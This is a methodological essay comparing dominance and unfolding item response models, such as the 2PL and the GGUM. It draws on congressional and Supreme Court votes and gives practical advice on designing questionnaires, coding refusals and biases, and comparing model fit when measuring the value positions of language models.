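Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's main example is the 116th House of Representatives, elected in 2018, for which standard methods gave implausible results. NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent left-wing Democrat, at the 90th percentile of her party for conservatism. It also put her three allies in the group known as the Squad, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, on the party's conservative side.

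The left-wing House Democrats known as the Squad regularly voted with Republicans against their own party. A dominance model, whose response curves only rise or only fall, can account for this only by placing them nearer to the Republicans. But their stated reasons were often the opposite of the Republican ones. On a $738 billion defense bill, Republicans complained that it provided too little money, while Ilhan Omar called it unconscionable to spend so much. Similarly, if a language model with an extreme position rejects moderate statements, a dominance model may estimate its position as moderate.

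Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted the GGUM and the two-parameter model to 846 votes by 438 members of that House. They also fitted both to 203 non-unanimous Supreme Court cases, from Justice Kagan's arrival to Justice Scalia's death, with the majority's side coded as one answer and dissent as the other. For the Court they added the Martin–Quinn model, a dominance model that lets justices' positions change over time. The log-likelihood in this table measures how probable the recorded votes are under each model, and values closer to zero are better:

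| Votes | Model | Log-likelihood | Average uncertainty in θ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | GGUM | −34,595 | 0.08 |
| House | Two-parameter | −37,308 | 0.12 |
| Supreme Court | GGUM | −540 | 0.22 |
| Supreme Court | Two-parameter | −563 | 0.26 |
| Supreme Court | Martin–Quinn | −554 | 0.37 |

In the House, the GGUM's log-likelihood advantage is about 2,700. The GGUM has one extra parameter for each of the 846 votes, and a useless extra parameter typically raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit, so useless parameters would account for roughly 420. This rough comparison suggests that the improvement is real. It is hard to see in classification accuracy, which is 96% for both models, because most House votes split along party lines and any reasonable model gets those right.

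The GGUM also places all four members of the Squad at the liberal end of the House, while the two-parameter model places them among the moderates. The GGUM's placement is probably better evidence for it than the smaller uncertainty in θ, because the model uses no data on the members' speeches or reputations. A wrong model can also give precise estimates.

The Supreme Court result is much less convincing. The GGUM gains only 23 over the two-parameter model, with 203 extra parameters. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested predictions on votes left out of the fitting, the GGUM and the Martin–Quinn model both got 81% right, and the Martin–Quinn model was very slightly ahead on one other measure. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery take this as evidence that the GGUM isn't overfitting. That seems fair, but the test doesn't show that it predicts justices' votes any better than the Martin–Quinn model.

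The GGUM does give a more sensible account of some individual cases. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, a 2015 state tax case, Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented from the right and Justices Ginsburg and Kagan from the left. The Martin–Quinn curve for this case is almost flat, as if ideology had nothing to do with the votes, while the GGUM curve peaks in the middle. For *Arizona v. United States*, which divided the Court from left to right, both models give similar curves that go in only one direction.

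Such peaks are common, though most votes don't have them. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that about 17% of votes in the 116th House had curves that changed direction within the range of members' positions. Across both chambers from the 110th to the 116th Congress, the share ranged from about 10% to 34%.

### Statements in a survey

Their most relevant test for value items is a survey on immigration, because it asked people to agree or disagree with statements. After dropping inattentive respondents and those who gave the same answer to every statement, they had 2,621 responses to ten statements with five answer options each. Some statements were deliberately moderate. They compared the GGUM with the graded response model, a dominance model for ordered answers.

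For the two moderate statements whose curves are shown, the graded response model's curves were nearly flat, so under that model the answers carried almost no information about respondents' positions. The GGUM's curves showed disagreement from respondents on both sides of the statements. The two models' estimated positions still correlated at 0.936. The GGUM's positions had a correlation of 0.627 with respondents' own descriptions of their ideology, against 0.618 for the graded response model, and it predicted 45% of answers correctly instead of 43%. In this survey, the choice of model greatly changed how informative individual items appeared but had little effect on respondents' estimated positions.

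### Other explanations for the peaks

Two-sided opposition could instead be the result of a second trait, such as party loyalty. If loyalty were lowest among members with the most extreme views, extreme members of the majority party would vote against its bills for reasons largely unrelated to the bills' position on the left-right scale. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery accept that a second trait of this kind would wrongly appear in the GGUM as two-sided opposition.

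An unrelated second trait causes less trouble. In a simulation of 100 voters and 400 votes, with two independent traits and no two-sided opposition, the GGUM's estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the first trait. But the GGUM can't represent the second trait. In the US Senate of 1972, which had a clear second dimension, the GGUM and a one-dimensional NOMINATE model each got 83% of votes right, while a two-dimensional NOMINATE model got 87%.

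A two-dimensional version of the two-parameter model fits the 116th House as well as the GGUM on the measures Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report, although it still places the Squad among the moderate Democrats on its main dimension. Fit statistics therefore can't establish whether the opposition was really two-sided, and the case that it was rests largely on what members said about their votes. Those statements don't explain why the legislators voted as they did. Extreme members might want to show voters how committed they are, or they might be holding out for a better bill. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery mention both possibilities and leave the question open.

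Using the GGUM when a dominance model is correct seems to worsen the results only slightly, at least with plenty of data. In data simulated from the two-parameter model, with 100 voters and 400 votes, the log-likelihood was −18,989 for that model and −19,021 for the GGUM. The estimated positions had a correlation of 0.999.

### Relaxing the GGUM's symmetry

Lei and Rodriguez compared their unfolding model with IDEAL and the GGUM on votes from 18 Houses, covering 1987 to 2022. They used normal noise in place of Gumbel noise and fitted each House separately. They left out unanimous votes and members who missed more than 40% of votes. They measured fit with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which favors models that make the recorded votes probable and penalizes complexity.

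Their model had a better WAIC than IDEAL in every House, so the unfolding model's advantage over the dominance model holds after a penalty for complexity and isn't limited to the Squad's first Congress. It also beat the GGUM in all but four Houses, where the GGUM was very slightly ahead. This suggests that two-sided opposition is often lopsided, which their model allows and the GGUM doesn't.

The same model can fit both kinds of curve within a single House. In an early procedural vote in the 116th House, all 230 Democrats present voted yes and all 197 Republicans voted no. The fitted probability of voting yes falls from left to right. In the first vote on the House's rules, the three Republicans who voted yes had moderate reputations, while the Democrats who voted no included Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, two of the most liberal members. The fitted curve for that vote is high in the middle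 and lower at both ends.

The two unfolding models' results differed most for the 107th House. Lei and Rodriguez's model explained about 64% of the votes better than the GGUM did, and it ranked seven Democrats as more centrist than the GGUM had. Six of the seven belonged to centrist groups within their party. The GGUM's two largest advantages were on votes to approve the House's journal, a summary of the previous day's business. Lei and Rodriguez discount these votes as idiosyncratic. They may well be right, but setting aside the other model's best results after seeing them warrants some skepticism.

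For the Supreme Court, Lei and Rodriguez used an unfolding model that let justices' positions change over time, and compared it with the Martin–Quinn model for 1937 to 2021. The unfolding model had a better WAIC in most terms, except in the late 1960s and the second half of the 1970s. The two models ranked the justices in much the same order, especially over the last 40 years, but their rankings differed sharply for 1949 to 1952. The Martin–Quinn model places Justices Frankfurter and Jackson in the center of the Court, while the unfolding model ranks them as the two most conservative justices in 1949 and 1950. Lei and Rodriguez think the unfolding model's ranking is closer to the usual view among historians.

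This comparison may understate how much two-sided dissent there was, because they coded votes to reverse the lower court's decision as "yes" and votes to uphold it as "no". Their model can fit a peak in "yes" votes but not a dip, so it can't describe a case in which judges in the middle vote to uphold and those at both ends vote to reverse. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery avoided the problem by coding votes with the majority as one answer and dissents as the other, whatever the majority decided.

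## Collecting language model answers that can tell the two models apart

To help choose between a dominance and an unfolding model, a questionnaire has to include statements for which the two predict different answers. A questionnaire can rank language models well without such statements. The tester also has to avoid ways of collecting and coding answers that flatten a real peak in agreement or create a false one.

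### Statements

The statements should include several intermediate ones, because both models fit extreme statements about equally well.

Intermediate statements are hard to write without joining two claims, and survey designers call such statements double-barrelled. If respondents agree only when they accept both halves, and they judge each half separately, the probability of agreement is the product of the probabilities of accepting each half. When the first half follows a rising 2PL curve (a = 2, b = −1) and the second a falling one (a = −2, b = 1), this product is 0.12, 0.49, 0.78, 0.49 and 0.12 at θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The resulting agreement curve is close to an unfolding curve, although each half follows a dominance curve.

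That does little harm if both halves are about taxes, because respondents at both ends really do reject the statement. It can do more harm if the halves are about different topics, as in "taxes should double and the army should shrink". If the keenest supporters of taxation in the sample also want a large army, agreement will fall at the top of the tax scale for reasons unrelated to tax. If views on the army are unrelated to views on tax and half the respondents want a smaller army, agreement will never rise above one half. It is safer for each statement to make a single claim.

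Testers should also skip Likert's step of reversing the scores of some statements. Reversing the worked item, "taxes should stay about where they are", would change agreement at θ = −2, 0 and 2 from 0.12, 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.88, 0.12 and 0.88. Lei and Rodriguez criticize the GGUM for being unable to fit this kind of dip. An analyst who reversed the item by mistake would probably get a nearly flat curve and discard a good statement.

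The simplest precaution is to store the answers as the language models gave them. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online political test. It codes answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree" and accounts for each statement's direction only when it calculates political positions. An unfolding analysis needs only one decision about direction. Changing the sign of every θ and δ leaves the GGUM's probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose which end of the scale is negative, for instance by giving "taxes should be abolished" a negative location.

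### Respondents

Each intermediate statement needs respondents on both sides of it, and a sample of language models may not include them. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine language models. Most of the models scored high on concern for others and low on dominance and willingness to cause harm. Kimi-K2 scored highest on dominance and opposition to equality. If a statement's location fell between Kimi-K2 and the other eight models, the curve on Kimi-K2's side would depend on one respondent.

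Adding more language models helps most, but many are close relatives. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly overlapping profiles. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses 6,544 entries from two public leaderboards and warns that these aren't 6,544 independently developed families. In its plot of estimated ability against average score, models derived from Mistral mostly fell on a separate branch. An analyst who treats related models as independent will be too confident in the fitted curve.

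Including versions of a model from before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes it follow requests, could widen the range. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared four such pairs on questionnaires that included the PVQ-40, a forty-item measure of Schwartz's basic values. Tuning raised scores on socially desirable values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, so untuned versions might supply lower scores on some scales. But tuning also raised the average share of the variation in PVQ-40 scores explained by the value each item targets, from 0.42 to 0.61. If the same statement is more discriminating for tuned models than for untuned ones, a single curve fitted to both may not describe either group well.

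Persona prompts, which tell a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, widen the range more easily. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight personas, such as left-wing, right-wing, young and old, and compared the changes in their answers with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity on the PVQ-40 averaged 0.60 across personas, and was 0.86 for the left-wing persona and 0.70 for the right-wing one. The changes were three to three and a half times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of scores across values.

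Personas could put respondents on both sides of a statement about taxes, but the fitted curve would then describe how language models portray people with different views. It might peak because the models have learned that radicals and conservatives both reject moderate statements, even if models answering without personas show no such pattern. I would therefore fit separate curves to answers given with and without personas before pooling the answers.

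Sampling the same language model repeatedly does not add new positions on the scale. *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, put 260 World Values Survey questions to four language models in English and two forms of written Chinese, 300 times each, and collected about 800,000 answers. If an analyst entered each repeat as a separate respondent, the standard errors of the item estimates could shrink by a factor of about 17, the square root of 300, even though the data would form only a few tight clusters. The formula would determine the shape of the curve between those clusters. Repeats are still useful for measuring each language model's chance of agreeing, so the analyst should combine them into one proportion per model and statement.

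### Biases toward yes, no and the first option

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever they believe, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in language models, which leaned toward "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no".

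A bias that is the same for every language model and statement does little harm to the comparison between the 2PL and the GGUM. Suppose it adds a constant k to the log-odds of agreeing. In the 2PL, this only changes the difficulty from b to b − k/a, so a rising curve still rises. In the GGUM, it changes the threshold from τ to τ − k/α, which makes the peak higher and wider if k is positive but doesn't move it.

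Answers that ignore the statement altogether do more damage. Suppose 30% of answers to the worked item are "agree" regardless of position. Agreement at θ = −2, −1 and 0 rises from 0.12, 0.53 and 0.88 to 0.38, 0.67 and 0.92. The curve still has a peak, but the gap between its top and its tails shrinks from 0.76 to 0.53. Neither the GGUM nor the 2PL allows for a minimum agreement rate well above zero, so the analyst will probably underestimate the item's discrimination.

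Biases that differ between language models can also change a curve's shape. If there are statements at both ends of the scale, a language model that agrees with everything will get an estimated position near the middle. Suppose "taxes should double" has a = 2 and b = 1, and half of the respondents placed at θ = 0 are there because they agree with everything. Observed agreement at θ = 0 would then be 0.56 instead of 0.12. It would fall to 0.50 at θ = 1 and rise to 0.88 at θ = 2, so the curve would have a false peak at θ = 0.

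A language model that rejects every statement is even more misleading, because the GGUM can fit its answers by placing the respondent far beyond all the statements. Several such respondents at the top of the scale would make agreement with extreme statements appear to fall there. Given Braun's result, a tester who finds unfolding in extreme statements should first check whether the respondents have a general tendency to say no.

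*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) presents the most detailed evidence on these biases. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 reasoning configurations, for 1.35 million trials. A plain yes-or-no question confounds the verdict with the word that expresses it and that word's position among the options. Huang separated the three by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", swapping the order of the options and replacing the answer words with neutral labels.

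Comparing only the "approve" and "oppose" versions can miss a large bias. For GPT-5.6 Luna, that comparison gave differences of only −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 at three levels of reasoning, because opposing effects hid a bias toward a verdict itself, regardless of the word or position that expressed it. The full design measured this bias at 0.42, 0.32 and 0.22. More reasoning reduced it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning cut the effect of position from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the effect of the answer word in place.

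Huang also found that the biases are largest when a language model is nearly undecided. If v is its stance on a dilemma, the fitted formula is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v ± m)/s))

where m is the shift caused by the wording and a smaller s means a more decisive model. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, an undecided language model (v = 0) says yes with probability 0.66 under one wording and 0.34 under the other. At v = 1 the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.94. If value statements behave in the same way, the bias will be largest where agreement is near one half. That is around b on a dominance curve and on the two slopes of an unfolding curve, exactly where the answers say most about position.

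A tester can reduce the problem by asking about each statement in both forms and both orders, converting every answer into agreement or disagreement with the original statement, and averaging. This differs from reverse-scoring because the statement stays the same. Song and colleagues presented their rating scales from high to low and from low to high for this reason. But averaging can make a language model look moderate when it isn't. A language model that always picks the first of five options will strongly agree under one order and strongly disagree under the other, so its average will be exactly in the middle. The tester should therefore keep the spread between versions as well as the average, as Huang recommends.

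This matters most for the small open models that a tester might add to get more respondents. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that option order biased most of the models under 34 billion parameters that they tested, but not the larger ones.

Another remedy is to drop the answer options. Huang asked language models to say in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the replies. Judges from two model families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. Free text can also show the direction of a disagreement. A language model that rejects "taxes should stay about where they are" may add that they should be lower. A classifier could record that, which would be more direct evidence of disagreement from below than a fitted GGUM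 can give.

### The language of the prompt

Han and Liu found that the answers of their four language models clustered more by language than by model, with English separate from both forms of Chinese. Moore and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. These results are partly compatible, because most questions in Han and Liu's data got similar answers in every language and only a minority got very different ones. Moore and colleagues also found less consistency on controversial topics, which are the ones that value questionnaires ask about.

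In Shao and colleagues' study, answers in Chinese scored higher than answers in English on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. Switching language could raise one score and lower another for the same model, so an analyst couldn't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

Pooling languages can hide a peak if a statement's location depends on the language. Suppose the worked item has its peak at θ = −1 in one language and at θ = 1 in another, and the sample is split evenly between them. Pooled agreement would be 0.50 at −1, 0.53 at 0 and 0.50 at 1, which is a low plateau even though the item has a sharp peak in each language. Fitting one language first and using the others to check the result avoids this problem.

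### Refusals

Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13.3% of items, even after retries. Invalid responses included refusals, replies that an item doesn't apply to an AI, and answers in the wrong format. The rate varied by model, from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was higher in English (17.2%) than in Chinese (9.5%). By topic, it was above 20% for loyalty and purity but below 3.4% for dominance.

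The share of valid answers also depends on the question format. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model, and how much is the instrument?* (2026) tested eight language models with several kinds of question. When the models rated outcomes on a verbal scale, 92.3% of answers were valid. When they had to state an exchange rate between outcomes, only 71.9% were valid and 8.6% were refusals.

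Studies usually drop refusals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, does so in its main analysis and then checks whether the results change when it fills each gap with the item's most common answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) drops the whole question if at least one language model always refused it. One of the dropped questions asked respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale, the kind of question most needed in a study of political position.

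Whether dropping refusals is safe depends on what they replace. Suppose that at θ = 0, 80% of the language models that would have agreed with the worked item decline to answer, and nobody else does. The table scores "agree" as 1, "disagree" as 0 and a middle answer as 0.5:

| θ | No refusals | Refusals dropped | Refusals coded as a middle answer | Refusals coded as "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
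| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Dropping the refusals nearly removes the peak, coding them as a middle answer flattens it into a plateau, and coding them as disagreement produces a dip where the peak should be.

Coding refusals wrongly can also create a peak. Suppose "taxes should double" follows the 2PL with a = 2 and b = 1, so that agreement is 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 at θ = 1, 2 and 3. Language models at θ = 2 refuse 60% of the time and those at θ = 3 refuse 90% of the time, whatever their answer would have been. If the tester codes refusals as middle answers, the average scores become 0.50, 0.65 and 0.55, and a dominance item appears to unfold. Dropping the refusals would have kept the curve correct, though few answers would remain at θ = 3.

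A third approach is an item response tree, which splits an answer into successive decisions and gives each its own curve. For a statement that a language model can accept, reject or refuse to judge, the probabilities are

P(refuse) = R

P(agree) = (1 − R) × A

P(disagree) = (1 − R) × (1 − A)

The curve A can be a 2PL or a GGUM. R can depend on the language model's general tendency to refuse, on its position θ, or on both.

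Psychometricians developed similar trees for people who choose the middle of a rating scale. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* notes that some choose it because they are neutral and others because they want to avoid giving an opinion. The neutral choice has a peaked curve, like the middle answer in the GPCM. *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category* estimates the hidden reason behind each middle answer. A language model's explicit refusal is visible in its text, so a tester who records refusals separately from "neither agree nor disagree" has less to estimate.

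However, a tree doesn't always help. If R depends only on a tendency to refuse that is unrelated to θ, the refusals carry no information about the curve A, and the tree gives the same estimate of A as dropping them would. This tree also wouldn't recover the peak lost in the table, because refusing there depended on the answer the language model would otherwise have given. The only way to fix that is to get the missing answers, perhaps by asking again in a format that draws fewer refusals.

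### Answer probabilities

A single answer gives little information about the shape of a curve. In the worked item, language models at θ = 0 and θ = 1 agree with probability 0.88 and 0.53, respectively. If the tester records only the most likely answer, both count as "agree", and the curve jumps from 0 to 1 and back instead of rising and falling smoothly. With many open models, the tester can record the probability of each answer option, which preserves the difference.

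*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* shows how to use these probabilities in a 2PL, a method known as fractional-response item response theory. If μ is the probability of a correct answer under the 2PL and q is the probability that the language model reports for it, each answer adds

q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)

to the total that the analyst maximizes. When q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a single answer. The method needs the average value of q to follow the curve, but it doesn't need a full theory of how q varies around it. It therefore seems possible to use the GGUM's probability of agreement for μ instead, although the paper considers only the 2PL and questions with right answers.

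In the paper's simulations, 100 respondents with binary answers and 50 with probabilities gave slightly better item estimates than 200 with binary answers. This is encouraging because distinct language models are scarce and the GGUM needs many respondents. But the size of the gain depends on the simulations' assumption that reported probabilities vary less than binary answers. Probabilities also can't make up for a lack of respondents on one side of a statement.

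Some providers don't report probabilities, and models that reason before answering may not have usable ones because they don't produce the answer first. In these cases, the tester can sample the answer repeatedly and use the proportion of samples that agree with the statement.

Mixing most-likely answers with probabilities can also distort the results. For 22 language models that appeared on both leaderboards, binary scores tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Converting the probabilities into most-likely answers brought average accuracy on the two leaderboards much closer together. Suppose a study of values has only most-likely answers for the language models above a statement and probabilities for those below it. One unit from the worked item's location, agreement would be 1 above it and 0.53 below it, so a symmetric peak would look lopsided.

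### Questionnaires and ordinary use

These precautions improve the measurement of how language models answer questionnaires, but models may reply to users differently. Song and colleagues compared the two in eight open models. To represent ordinary use, they took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. Human ratings had already linked many of the replies to Schwartz's values or to the Big Five personality traits. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits.

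Two questionnaires about the same values produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between questionnaires and replies was only about 0.3 for values and between 0.1 and 0.3 for personality traits. Each model's correlation is noisy because it is calculated from only ten values or five traits, but the difference between the averages was statistically significant. The human data make the replies less likely to explain the low correlations, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking. The personas' human-like shifts also disappeared, with an average cosine similarity of −0.03.

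One likely reason is that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Language models could usually identify the value or trait behind an item, but almost never the one behind a reply to a user. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, answers to different items about the same trait became less consistent. The effect was clear for personality and weaker for values.

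A language model that recognizes what a set of statements is about can affect the results of both kinds of response model. It can answer all the statements in line with one position, which makes the fitted curves steep. It can also recognize "taxes should stay about where they are" as the moderate option. A peak in questionnaire answers is therefore a reason to look for the same pattern in replies to users. For example, researchers could check whether language models at both ends of the scale are less likely than those in the middle to defend current taxes when someone asks for advice.

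## Fitting both models and comparing their fit

A tester can fit a dominance model and an unfolding model to the same answers and see which describes them better. The safest order is to plot the answers, fit both models, compare their fit while penalizing complexity, check each item, and then predict answers left out of the fitting.

Suppose 43 language models each respond to 46 statements with two possible answers, giving 1,978 answers in total. The 2PL has 92 item parameters and the GGUM has 138, so there are about 21 answers per item parameter under the 2PL and 14 under the GGUM. Each statement's three GGUM parameters have to be estimated from the 43 answers to that statement.

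### Plotting the answers

The tester should first give each language model a provisional position, then plot how the share of language models that agree with each statement changes with position. Intermediate statements shouldn't count toward this position, because nobody yet knows how to score them. One simple score is the number of extreme high-tax statements a language model accepts minus the number of extreme low-tax statements it accepts. The 2PL and the GGUM treat extreme statements almost identically, so this score favors neither. The tester should use it only for the plot.

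If the tester sorts 43 language models into five groups, each point on the plot represents eight or nine answers, and the observed share that agree has a standard error of about 0.17 when the true share is 0.50. A rise in agreement from 0.12 to 0.88 and back, as in the worked item, would be easy to see, but noise could easily hide a flatter peak that goes from 0.29 to 0.73 and back.

### Fitting the curves

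Comparing the two models requires fitting both to the same answers from the same respondents, with refusals treated the same way and no items reverse-coded. For ordered answers, the GPCM is the natural model to compare with the GGUM because the GGUM approaches it as statements become more extreme.

Most programs assume that respondents' positions follow a normal distribution. They alternate between estimating those positions and adjusting the item curves, and they stop when the estimates barely change from one round to the next. If a program reaches its maximum number of rounds first, the fit has not converged and its estimates aren't reliable.

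The GGUM often fails to converge on dominance data. Guan (2018), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Fit Statistics*, generated answers from known models and allowed the program up to 200 iterations. The GGUM failed to converge on 28.5% to 70% of the data sets generated from the 2PL, depending on the number of respondents and items, but on at most 2.5% of those generated from the GGUM itself. This is probably because a rising curve doesn't determine the GGUM's location δ, so the program keeps moving δ outward with almost no improvement in fit. Repeated failure to converge is therefore weak evidence for a dominance model.

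A fit can converge without reaching the best solution. Guan also ran the program with a limit of a million rounds, and every fit converged. On the 2PL data, the average log-likelihood was −11,864 for the 2PL and −11,887 for the GGUM. But the GGUM can approximate a 2PL as closely as we like, so its best log-likelihood can't be meaningfully lower than the 2PL's. If the fitted GGUM's log-likelihood is meaningfully lower, the program hasn't found the best GGUM solution, and the tester should try other starting values.

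A respondent who rejects intermediate statements is also hard to place, because two positions are plausible, one on each side of the scale. Extreme statements provide most of the information about which is right. If a language model rejects both the worked item and "taxes should double" (a = 2, b = 1), its two answers together are about eight times as probable at θ = −2 as at θ = 2.

Lei and Rodriguez found that, under the GGUM, 61% of respondents in the immigration survey that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery analyzed had more than one peak in their estimated position. They warn against short questionnaires made up mostly of intermediate statements. A program that explores the possible positions step by step can settle on one side and produce estimates that are far too certain, so they suggest having it occasionally try a jump to the mirror-image position.

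### Penalties for complexity

The GGUM has more parameters than the 2PL, so it can fit better just by following noise. Two common measures correct for this:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2v

BIC = −2 ln L + v ln N

Here L is the likelihood, v is the number of parameters and N is the number of respondents. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. In the study with 43 language models, the GGUM has 46 more parameters than the dominance model, so its log-likelihood must be more than 46 higher to give a lower AIC. It must be about 87 higher to give a lower BIC. If N is instead the number of answers, 1,978, the difference needed for the BIC is about 175, so analysts should report which N they used.

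About six intermediate statements like the worked item, among the 46, would be enough to give the GGUM the better AIC, and about eleven would give it the better BIC. This estimate assumes that the language models are spread evenly over θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and that we know their positions, and it ignores chance gains on the other items. Under these assumptions, the best 2PL for the worked item is a flat line, and the GGUM's log-likelihood for that item is about eight higher on average.

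The WAIC, the measure used in the roll-call comparisons, requires a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best value. Its penalty depends on how much the log-probability of the recorded answers varies over those ranges, not on the number of parameters. A parameter that hardly affects the predictions adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the WAIC suits the GGUM's extreme items, where the answers barely determine δ.

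### How often the AIC finds the right model

Alzarouni and De Ayala, in *Assessing Model Fit of the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, tested the AIC on simulated data with 10, 20 or 40 items and 500 to 3,000 respondents. They generated 100 data sets for each combination. When the GGUM had produced two-way answers, the AIC always identified it correctly. When the 2PL had produced them, the AIC wrongly chose the GGUM at these rates:

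| Respondents | 10 items | 20 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 4% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 5% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 5% | 0% |

With ten items, more respondents made the AIC worse at identifying the correct model. Alzarouni and De Ayala explain that the penalty doesn't always compensate for complexity in a short questionnaire, but that seems incomplete. Ten useless parameters should raise the log-likelihood by about five on average, however many respondents there are, and the AIC requires a gain of ten. In the ten-item data sets where the AIC wrongly favored the GGUM, the GGUM's median advantage in AIC rose from 32 with 500 respondents to 171 with 3,000, and both gaps are larger than overfitting alone should produce.

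The software may be partly responsible. Alzarouni and De Ayala used one program for the GGUM and another for the 2PL, and the two may have calculated the likelihood differently or stopped at solutions of different quality. Guan fitted every model with the same program and found that the AIC and BIC identified dominance data almost every time, even for questionnaires with five items and ordered answers. With ten such items, Alzarouni and De Ayala's AIC was right only 66% to 72% of the time. The two studies also generated their items differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the software, but it still gives a good reason to fit both models in one program.

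A common rule of thumb is that a model has no support if its AIC is more than 10 above the lowest. Anyone who applied this rule in the ten-item simulations would have been confident in the wrong model. The AIC also only ranks the candidate models. When Alzarouni and De Ayala generated answers from a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum rate of agreement to the 2PL, that model never had the lowest AIC, even though it was one of the candidates.

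Guan's results for unfolding data were less favorable. With ordered answers generated by the GGUM, the AIC identified the correct model about 83% of the time, and with two-option answers it did worse in small samples. But Guan followed an earlier study and left out the four items nearest the middle of the scale, because they are hard to estimate with dominance models. The two models differ most on these items, so a questionnaire that included them should make it easier to choose between the models.

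Guan's smallest sample had 250 respondents, and Alzarouni and De Ayala's had 500, so neither study shows how the AIC would perform with 43. A tester can find out by fitting the 2PL to the real answers, using it to generate several hundred artificial data sets of the same size, and fitting both models to each. The artificial respondents should have the same clustered positions as the real ones. If the GGUM's advantage in the real data is larger than in nearly all the artificial sets, the 2PL does not explain that advantage well.

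### Checking each item

The model with the better AIC can still describe some items badly. Researchers who use the GGUM often check this with an adjusted chi-square statistic. It begins with the ordinary chi-square, which compares the number of respondents who gave each answer (O) with the number the model predicts (E):

χ² = sum of (O − E)² / E

Analysts calculate it for single items, pairs and triples. Pairs and triples are generally more sensitive, since a wrong model can still match the overall share who agree with one statement. They then rescale the result to a sample of 3,000 and divide by the degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of cells minus one:

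adjusted ratio = [df + 3,000(χ² − df)/N] / df

The usual rule that a ratio above 3 indicates misfit doesn't work with 43 respondents. A pair of two-way items has 3 degrees of freedom, and chance alone gives a χ² above 5 about one time in six. Yet a χ² of 5 would give an adjusted ratio of about 48, and a χ² of 2 would give about −22.

The ratio also works poorly with large samples. When Alzarouni and De Ayala fitted the GGUM to two-way answers from dominance models, the ratio with its usual cutoff detected the misfit in at most 20% of data sets. They explain this with an item that follows a 2PL with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. A GGUM with α = 1.45, δ = 2.85 and τ = −2.8 gives almost the same curve between θ = −3 and 3, the range the statistic covers, and its curve turns down only near the end of that range. *Can the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model Fit Dominance Responses?*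 also reports that the GGUM can produce overlapping item response curves when the GPCM generated the answers.

The ratio did better with four ordered answers, where a cutoff of about 0.75 worked reasonably well. But it shouldn't be used to choose between the models. In Guan's simulations, choosing by the ratio was correct about 98% of the time when the GGUM had generated ordered answers, but less than a quarter of the time when the 2PL had generated two-way answers. Another common statistic, M2, is computed from the answers to single items and pairs of items. Choosing by M2 was correct for fewer than 2% of the same 2PL data sets. Neither statistic penalizes the GGUM's extra parameters as the AIC does.

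For a small set of language models, simulation again works better. The tester generates many sets of answers from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. For example, in a group of nine language models at the top of the scale, between five and nine might agree with a statement in nearly every set simulated from the 2PL. If only one of the nine actually agreed, the curve predicts too much agreement there.

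### Predicting hidden answers

The last step is to hide some answers, fit both models to the rest and predict the hidden ones. The tester should hide individual answers at random, so that every language model and every statement still has enough data. If they hide a different tenth each time, ten rounds will hide each of the 1,978 answers once.

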